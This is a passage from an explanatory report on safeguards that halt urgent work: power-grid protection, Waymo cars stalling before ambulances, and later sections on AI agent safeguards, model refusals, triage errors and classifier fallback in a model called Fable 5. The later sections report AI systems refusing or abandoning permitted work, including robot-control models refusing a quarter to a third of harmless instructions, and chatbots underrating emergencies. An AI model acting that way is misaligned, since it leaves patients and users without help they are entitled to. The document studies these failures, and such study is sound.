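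Automatic load shedding couldn't stop the collapse either. It had saved the British grid in 2019, when there was too little power, but in Spain the first problem was too much voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The shedding may have made the problem slightly worse, although by then the grid would probably have collapsed anyway.

The generators' protection was not the only cause of the cascade. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists oscillations, poor voltage control and differences in how the equipment regulated voltage among many interacting causes. The voltage was also actually high, so a generator that stayed connected might have been damaged, whereas the British generators had mistaken a disturbance for a broken connection. Ride-through rules could have slowed the cascade, but somebody would still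 have had to bring the voltage down.

### Data centres that leave the grid

Large customers can unbalance a grid as badly as generators can. Data centres, including those that train AI models, have back-up batteries and generators, and their protection equipment switches them to this supply when the mains voltage looks abnormal. This is close to an ideal safe state for the owner, because the computers keep working, but the grid suddenly has far more power than its customers are using.

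On the morning of 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose from a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a preliminary timeline from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. Relays and breakers disconnected the line in two to three cycles of the 60-hertz supply, or at most a twentieth of a second. They then reconnected it repeatedly, which is normal because many faults disappear by themselves. This fault persisted, so the line tripped again each time.

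Twenty-four seconds after the first trip, data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. A second group, using 1,099 MW, disconnected about a minute later. These figures add up to more than PJM's total of 3,800 MW, but on either count it was the largest such event in PJM's history. Dominion's area lost about a fifth of its demand.

PJM attributes the second wave to the first. With so much demand gone, the voltage rose, and protection systems at other data centres switched them to back-up power. This is the same kind of feedback as in Spain. However, the final attempts to reconnect the line ended only ten seconds before the second wave, so they may have contributed too.

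The event did not harm other customers. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. But similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 had involved about 1,500 MW each, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, an article on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. He compared them with the wind and solar inverters of a few years earlier.

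American regulators are now applying the same remedy. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, would make data centres stay connected for at least a quarter of a second if the voltage fell below half its normal level, for two seconds if it was between 80% and 90%, and for one second if it rose to between 110% and 120%. The shortest of these periods is about five times as long as the relays in Virginia took to clear the fault. A data centre that met the requirements could therefore stay connected through a single fault of that kind, and its batteries could keep the computers running.

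On 16 November, PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve rules that would keep data centres connected during disturbances, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has its own ride-through requirements and demands detailed computer models to check that data centres can meet them, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher.

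National rules are further behind. In May 2026, NERC asked grid companies to work with data centres on ride-through but did not require them to (*Essential Action to Industry*, 2026). In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. NERC submitted its proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). But this first set of standards covers matters such as connection requirements and data for computer models, and PJM does not expect national minimum ride-through times until 2027.

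The size limit could also leave a gap. When NERC issued its May alert, it was planning to register data centres of 20 MW or more. According to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026), the version that passed a final industry ballot in October applies only to data centres of at least 50 MW that are connected at 100 kilovolts or above. A 40-MW data centre is too small to disrupt the grid by itself, but Britain's small generators were much smaller and still mattered because so many of them had the same settings.

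### Fast-trip settings in California

In July 2021, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern and central California, began making some of its relays more sensitive to reduce the risk of wildfire. If a branch falls on a power line, sparks can set fire to the dry grass below. In areas where that risk is high, the new settings cut the power within about a tenth of a second.

Relays on such lines normally wait longer, so a fuse near the fault can blow first and only a few homes lose power. With the fast settings, a bird or a balloon can black out a much larger area. Crews then have to inspect the line before restoring power, which can take hours in the mountains.

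PG&E reported that its equipment started 68% fewer fires on the protected lines in 2022 than it did on average from 2018 to 2020. The California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, counted more than 500 unplanned outages affecting over 560,000 customers in roughly the first three months of the programme. These figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate outages per fire prevented. Weather also affects how many fires start each year.

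Neither figure measures the harm very well. Most fires started by power lines stay small, but the Camp Fire, which a PG&E line started in 2018, killed 85 people. Preventing one fire like that could justify many outages. A few hours without power is a nuisance for most households but can be fatal for someone on a ventilator at home. If the ventilator's battery lasts four hours, a three-hour outage does no harm, but a six-hour one is an emergency. PG&E usually warns customers before it shuts off power because of dangerous winds, which gives them time to charge batteries or leave, but a fast trip comes without warning.

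PG&E limits the outages by turning the fast settings on only when conditions make a fire more likely. This is sensible because the settings prevent very few fires when the grass is wet, while an outage is just as dangerous for someone on a ventilator. To find out whether the settings prevent more harm than the remaining outages cause, the utility would need to check on customers with medical equipment after each outage, as the Philadelphia researchers did for blocked drug orders.

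## What happens when driverless cars stop and wait for a human?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street to wait for advice from a remote worker. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Stopped Waymo cars have also got in the way of emergency crews in Austin and Dallas. But Waymo cars have also failed to stop when they should have, driving into closed freeway lanes and past a school bus that was picking up children. Making the cars less ready to stop would reduce the first danger but could easily increase the second.

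### What the remote worker does

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over when its software can't handle a situation, so it needs a safe state. Engineers call this a "minimal risk condition", and for a car it usually means stopping, preferably at the side of the road. Stopping at every confusing roadworks sign would strand a lot of passengers, so companies also employ people to give the car guidance on request.

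In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff can give Aurora's driverless lorries information or advice but can't drive them. The lorry follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so.

Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar arrangement. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to an available qualified worker. The worker might confirm what the car has detected or suggest a path around an obstacle, and then takes the next question, usually from a different car. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may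 be enough if the cars need help at different times.

Driving a car remotely would be riskier because of the transmission delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel between a car and Waymo's workers in the Philippines, and a car going 35 miles an hour covers about 4 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters when a car has stopped to wait for an answer. Waymo has a tool that lets a worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

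The companies differ on what should happen if nobody answers. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if no answer comes "for whatever reason", for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose their connection, but if a car is connected and all the workers are busy, it may wait where it is.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes the software sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and found that they worked well enough in smaller outages.

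Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. The first lights went out around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

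Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made a total of 1,593 stops lasting two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had there. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

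These figures don't measure how badly the cars obstructed the streets, because a two-minute stop at the kerb and a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance each count once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that, at a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, perhaps because cars returning to their depots still had to cross dark junctions.

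The fire department recorded three incidents in which Waymo cars interfered with its work. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and spent time moving it. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a stalled Waymo car on the way. Staff phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Soon after 5:32, another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, although an earlier crew had already got through.

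The hotline was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. This weakness may predate the blackout. SFMTA notes that during another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

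The city doesn't report what was wrong with the ambulance's patient or whether the delay did any harm. For someone in cardiac arrest, 40 minutes would almost certainly have been fatal. The queue of confirmation requests could plausibly explain that delay, since it began to build at about 5 p.m., but it can't explain the car at the substation nearly three hours earlier.

### How a queue of cars builds up

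Waymo hasn't published how many requests the cars sent that evening or how many people were answering them, but hypothetical numbers can still show how quickly such a system falls behind.

Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they clear 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send ten requests a minute, and the workers are idle half the time. Then the power goes out and the cars send 50 a minute. The queue grows by 30 cars every minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. If the workers answer in order, the last car in the queue waits another 15 minutes.

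The delays also outlast the surge. If requests drop back to ten a minute, the workers can shorten the queue by only ten cars a minute, so clearing it takes half an hour.

Doubling the staff would cut the last car's wait from 15 minutes to two and a half. Halving the number of requests would shorten the wait equally, with half as many cars in the queue. Reducing requests is probably also easier, because a company can change the software in advance, while extra workers have to be available on the evening of the blackout.

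A real queue would grow more slowly in one respect, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send a new request at every junction. But in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of Waymo's stalled cars were blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars first. He suspects that companies in this industry manage their queues poorly, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Answering requests in order is a bad rule if the 300th car in the queue is blocking an ambulance.

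The cars' requests surged together because the cars ran similar software and met the same dark traffic lights, much as solar inverters with identical settings disconnect together. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people during such a surge, when they are most needed.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has since made two changes to shorten the queue. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert so staff can respond sooner. At the March hearing, Waymo took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" and said it had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

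Marking the blackout area is a sensible fix because it spares the cars from asking for help they mostly don't need. The 7,000 crossings support this, although a remote worker may have confirmed some of them, and the cars probably asked for help at the harder junctions. The fix won't do much in an earthquake, when the cars would face rubble, damaged roads and people directing traffic by hand.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the earthquake problem days after the blackout. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser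 to the federal road safety regulator, said the problem should have been obvious because California loses power all the time.

Waymo's later filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests, though some experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote workers. If Waymo is right, a complete loss of connection might have caused less obstruction, because it would have given the cars a reason to pull over.

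Smith objects to the design as well as the staffing. He doubts that a car paused in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition, and he has spent four years arguing that the industry's definition of the term should include a minimum standard. He is right that it matters where the car stops. A stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, but at a busy junction other drivers have to swerve around it, and an ambulance may not be able to get past.

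Koopman's criticism and Smith's also suggest different remedies. More staff and faster answers would shorten the wait. Requiring the car to leave the lane if no answer comes would make the wait less dangerous, even if the company misjudged its staffing again. The second remedy seems more dependable, although a car boxed in by traffic may have nowhere to go.

### Austin and Dallas

In Austin and Dallas, the cars came upon emergency scenes where police and firefighters were changing the normal traffic rules on the spot. No blackout had overloaded the remote workers in those cities.

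Shortly before 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in a bar district in Austin. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance. An officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker system, and after at least a minute the car drove into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*.

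An ambulance service commander later told a council meeting that the ambulance had taken another route. The service said the car had not significantly affected patient care, and city officials repeated this at the meeting.

That assurance covered the first blockage. Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymo cars lined up at another junction, with ambulances backing up behind them, the Austin Chronicle reports. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff. Waymo was also supposed to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but the commander said the zone it set up was much smaller.

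Waymo confirmed that its car had blocked the ambulance. The company did not attend the council meeting, and said it had already answered the officials' questions and given them a confidential account of the event, including planned improvements. It has therefore not publicly explained why the cars failed to follow the hand signals. An Austin police lieutenant said the department had noticed since 2023 that driverless cars obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers.

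On 28 May 2026, a gas explosion and fire at a Dallas apartment building killed three people. Body-camera video shows a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, approaching an empty Waymo car sitting sideways in a nearby street. He told it to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel. When a remote worker came on the speaker, Banda said there was a fire around the corner and the car had to move.

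The worker asked Banda to wait. After more than 30 seconds, the worker said the system seemed to be having a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself, and the worker first asked for his agency and badge number. The exchange took about three and a half minutes, according to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo*.

Waymo said the car was making a three-point turn to leave, as other cars were doing, and was giving way to traffic when Banda approached. It said the street stayed clear and other vehicles passed "unimpeded". But Banda said another fire engine was coming down the street with hoses the crews needed, and Fox 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the car as partially blocking the route. Both accounts could be true, because a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine.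 Neither news report establishes that the car delayed a fire engine.

Asking for identification is meant to stop people from posing as police officers to steal the car. Theft was unlikely here, though, because a uniformed officer was on video and there was a fire nearby. The worker could have released the car and taken the badge number afterwards, which is how emergency access usually works.

### When the cars should have stopped

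On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from all the state's freeways, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV was most concerned about the workers and equipment in construction zones, where similar incidents had happened in May.

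The ban took effect on 11 November and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, but its cars kept running on ordinary streets. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals.

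These incidents involved officers' hand signals, as in Austin. There, the cars stayed put when officers waved them on, while the recall concerns cars that moved when officers wanted them to stop. Making the cars more cautious would probably have worsened the first problem, and making them less cautious would probably have worsened the second. Cars that understood hand signals better would make both mistakes less often.

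A remote worker's mistake can also cause a car to abandon a correct stop. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while it was loading children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, records no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

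The outcome would have been better if the car had not asked, or had kept waiting. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but Markey's office argues that this case casts doubt on that. The car can probably reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But it asked about the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had less basis for overruling the answer. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report in March.

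### The crash record

In their first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, according to Waymo's reply to Markey.

The figure comes from the company, but the difference is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't reverse the conclusion. The known harm from the stops is small by comparison. They delayed several emergency crews, but none of the accounts from San Francisco, Austin or Dallas links a death or injury to a stopped car.

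A crash count leaves out the harm done when a stalled car blocks an ambulance, because there is no collision. City records would also miss much of that harm. SFMTA says its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports during the blackout, and that its count of incidents is far too low. The harm could also grow faster than the fleet. Ten stalled cars scattered across a city are a nuisance, but several hundred on evacuation routes after an earthquake could kill people.

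The low crash rate is a good reason to keep the cars on the road. Some of their caution presumably helps to produce it, so removing that caution could lead to more deaths. But the crash rate doesn't excuse leaving cars in front of ambulances, because most of the changes that would have helped in San Francisco don't require a car to take more risks at a junction. Waymo could have suspended service earlier, answered the hotline, or had the cars wait at the kerb.

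### California's response rules

California approved new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override, so that a firefighter can move a car. These requirements partly carry out a 2024 state law, and the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

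Local emergency officials can now also declare an area off limits by sending the companies an electronic message. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to giving that instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to get out.

A 30-second limit on answering would have made the 53-minute call in San Francisco a clear violation. It might have done less in Dallas, had the rules applied there, because much of the delay in releasing the car came after the remote worker had started talking to Banda.

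The 30-second limit also applies only to calls from first responders, not to the cars' own requests for advice. The DMV's announcement mentions licensing and training standards for remote staff, but no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. In another surge of requests, a company could therefore leave cars standing at junctions without breaking the rule, as long as it had enough staff free to answer the hotline. An order to clear an area might not move the cars either. During the blackout, San Francisco sent companies "avoid the area" messages about the fire at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and a Waymo car was blocking the street minutes later.

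No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to Markey's office, and all seven companies refused to tell the office how often their remote staff help the cars. Regulators can't judge whether 70 workers are enough for 3,000 cars without knowing how often the cars request help and how long they wait for it. California's rules give regulators some of this information by requiring companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised.

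## How often do safeguards on AI agents block urgent, legitimate work?

There are no good figures for how often safeguards block legitimate work in real emergencies. In simulations, safeguards blocked anywhere from under 2% to 91% of legitimate tasks. Some added almost no delay, while one made tasks take more than four times as long. Most of these tests involved non-urgent coding, office work or household chores.

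Researchers have also tested AI models on written medical questions. The models rarely refused to answer, but they sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care.

### Advice, approval and acting alone

The harm from blocking an agent depends on how much people rely on it to act. If a safeguard blocks a hospital agent that only recommends drug doses, the doctor can order the drug without the recommendation. If the agent drafts orders for the doctor to approve, she has to notice that a draft is missing and write the order herself. If the agent places orders on its own, the patient may wait until a nurse asks where the drug is.

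The same applies to emergency dispatch. If a safeguard blocks an agent that only suggests questions to a call-taker, the call can continue without it, but a blocked agent that answers calls itself would have to hand the caller to a person at once. In a grid control room, there may be no time for a person to step in. The Iberian grid collapsed about half a minute after the first generators tripped, so an agent that needed an operator's approval could have helped only if the operator had answered within seconds.

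Most tests of safeguards let the agent act alone in a simulation, where a blocked task fails. In practice, a doctor or grid operator who was watching might finish the same task in a few seconds, so the failure rates don't measure how often safeguards cause harm.

### Coding and desktop work

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested 15 written rules for coding agents, which they derived from 461 records of agents misbehaving. One rule forbids an agent to weaken a failing software test unless the task calls for it. The agent reads the relevant rules before it acts, but nothing intercepts its commands, so a false stop occurs when the agent itself gives up legitimate work.

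An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 100 coding tasks three times with a set of rules and three times without them. Each task combined ordinary work with one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The rules cut the share of runs with misbehaviour from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised the share of fully successful runs from 21.7% to 35.0%.

Because of the rules, the agent left some legitimate work undone in 55 of the 300 guarded runs (18%). The rules also prevented misbehaviour in 29 of those runs, but they brought no benefit in the other 26. Dai and Wang concluded that the main remaining problem was agents abandoning the rest of a job after a rule applied to one part of it.

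The 18% probably overstates the problem for ordinary work, because every task contained a trap. Even without the rules, agents completed all the legitimate work in only 49% of runs, compared with 42% for agents with the rules, and that difference could be due to chance.

The average run took 97.0 seconds with the rules and 93.3 without. A delay of under four seconds would rarely matter, even in an emergency. But the average includes runs in which the agent gave up early, so it may understate how much the rules slowed the work. It also leaves out the time a person would need to notice and finish the incomplete work, which could easily be several minutes.

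*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a safeguard in which a second AI model reviewed each action of an agent operating a desktop computer before the action ran. If the reviewer blocked an action, it explained why, and the agent could try twice more. If the reviewer blocked both of those attempts too, the run ended.

The 45 tasks were ordinary requests with a hidden hazard. In one, the user asked the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also held other history the agent should have kept. The agent safely completed 28 of the 45 tasks without the reviewer and 28 with it. The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted the agent on a task the agent had completed safely without it. One false stop is too few to estimate a rate, but the reviewer's benefit was also very small.

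### A simulated medical record

Fixed rules did better in a test that included medical work. The safeguards in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) are ordinary program code that checks an agent's action against a rule. For example, an airline's agent can cancel a ticket only if the ticket belongs to the customer asking.

The medical part of the study had 300 tasks, such as looking up patients' records and ordering drugs. An agent running on GPT-5 with specialised tools succeeded in 67% of them when the code enforced 23 rules, and in 59% when the rules appeared only in its instructions. With more general tools and no enforcement, it succeeded in 64%, and the difference from 67% may be due to chance. Without enforcement, the agent broke at least one rule in 23% of tasks with the specialised tools and 39% with the general ones.

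After reading the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking an agent's actions helped it finish more tasks because the error message names the broken rule, so the agent can correct its mistake and try again. Each retry takes time, though, and they measured whether tasks succeeded but not how long they took.

The result may also not apply to emergencies, because the test left out the rules most likely to block legitimate treatment. The researchers did not implement ten rules that required medical expertise, such as which dosage units suit which drugs. These rules are the closest equivalent to the dose limits on infusion pumps, which can block an unusual dose that a patient needs.

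Another rule required authorisation to access a patient's record, and the researchers gave the simulated user the patient information needed to pass the check. Emergency departments sometimes treat unconscious patients whom nobody can identify, and in those cases the same rule could keep the agent from helping at all unless staff had an override.

### Robots

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared safeguards for robots in a simulated household. The safeguards were meant to stop people from tricking a robot into doing harm, such as starting a fire. The paper also counted how many safe chores each safeguard wrongly blocked.

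The safeguards blocked between 1.67% and 91% of safe chores. The one that blocked 91% was the best at stopping harmful chores, which is unsurprising because it blocked nearly everything. It was also the slowest, because it consulted a language model before each of the robot's actions. Chores took 4.45 times as long on average.

With the fastest safeguard, chores took 0.96 times as long on average as with none. The time was shorter because the average includes blocked chores, which end early, not because the robot worked faster. For chores that the robot was allowed to finish, the delays were therefore probably longer than the averages suggest.

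A language model that controls a robot can also refuse an instruction without any separate safeguard. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models in the role of a robot that looks after patients. On average, they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, well above other Claude models.

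The study calls such refusals rare because 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions. That description seems generous, since at the average rate, a patient who asked the robot for help eight times could expect about one refusal. Anthropic has since released newer Opus models, so the figure for Opus 4.6 may no longer apply to the model a hospital would use.

### Refused medical questions

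Models refuse far less often when they only answer medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages, or 3,600 questions per model. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 0.44% of them, or about 16. About 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, and none were in English or German. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none.

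*HealMed* counted only explicit refusals that contained no useful information, so it could have missed evasive answers. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) also counted answers that gave only general safety advice. A model checked 1,600 medical answers for refusals and found none, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous and may have warranted refusal.

Models that rarely refuse overall can still refuse more often on the most important questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military questions and found that the highest refusal rate was only 1.7%, but refusals tended to concentrate on high-stakes subjects, such as when soldiers may use force and how they should handle detainees. In medicine, models might similarly refuse questions about overdoses, because a nurse treating a poisoned patient and someone planning a poisoning may both ask how much of a drug is lethal.

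### Emergencies that chatbots underrated

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to consult it before deciding whether to see a doctor. If the chatbot underestimates an emergency, the person may stay at home and lose hours before getting care. Researchers call this error under-triage, from triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

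The best-known figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health advice directly to the public. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

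ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. But the 64 responses came from only four cases, two about a severe asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health did not underrate any emergencies.

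ChatGPT Health seems to have recognised familiar emergencies but underestimated the urgency of cases where the patient was still getting worse. In one asthma case, its explanation described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The 52% also depends heavily on the form of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency cases. With the original instructions, which required the models to answer with a letter and forbade clarifying questions, they underrated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in the way a patient might describe them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%.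 It was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter.

Every free answer scored as an error advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the scorers put these answers in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many free answers also made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, which is reasonable in a conversation but can't work in a test that ends after one reply.

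In an earlier experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers. When it had to answer by picking a letter, it chose the emergency option only 4 times in 25.

The 52% therefore doesn't measure the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. Asthma is still a concern, though. With the original instructions, all of the six models' errors came from one asthma case, and someone whose breathing is failing may not be able to wait for a same-day appointment.

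Results for psychiatric emergencies were better. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The plausible range is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. The test allowed only one message and one reply, so it couldn't show whether a follow-up question would have corrected these mistakes.

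ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard for people with suicidal thoughts, a banner that links to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared unpredictably. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results, which had no bearing on the risk of suicide.

### Fallback to a weaker model

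Some safeguards pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with this arrangement in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request for dangerous uses, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flags a request, an Opus model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic said at launch that it had set the classifiers conservatively, so they would sometimes flag harmless requests. It also said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

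A fallback usually does less harm than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. The user has to wait while the request runs again, and may get a worse answer from the second model. In cybersecurity the loss of quality is considerable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 ends up answering.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that users see a notice when the model changes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to make its safeguard on AI development work visible also, after researchers complained. A visible notice is especially important in urgent work, because someone who knows that a weaker model has answered can check the answer or ask elsewhere.

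Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The update it announces cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by the company's later standard.

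*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless health questions during the first weeks of Fable 5's release. Fallbacks were linked to disease names and how people phrased their questions, rather than to signs of dangerous intent. Words strongly associated with a fallback included "survive" (95%), "cancer" (90%) and "cured" (87%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 questions that had triggered a fallback.

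Frightened patients and their relatives are likely to use these words. Still, a fallback isn't a refusal, and the weaker model may have answered most of these questions well. To find out whether the switch did any harm, researchers would have to compare the two models' answers, especially to urgent questions.

The August update should also help clinicians, but Fable 5 still falls back on many toxicology requests, which could include a doctor's question about an unusual poisoning. Claude Opus 5 would normally answer the doctor instead. Anthropic says Opus 5 doesn't fall back on biology questions, although it has safeguards of its own.

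Automatic fallback is off by default for software that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface. Unless the developer has set it up, a blocked request returns only a stated reason for stopping, with no answer. The reply carries the standard web code for a successful request, so a carelessly written hospital program might not detect the block. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An agent summarising the record of a poisoned patient could therefore stop because of a toxicology report, even if the doctor's request was harmless.

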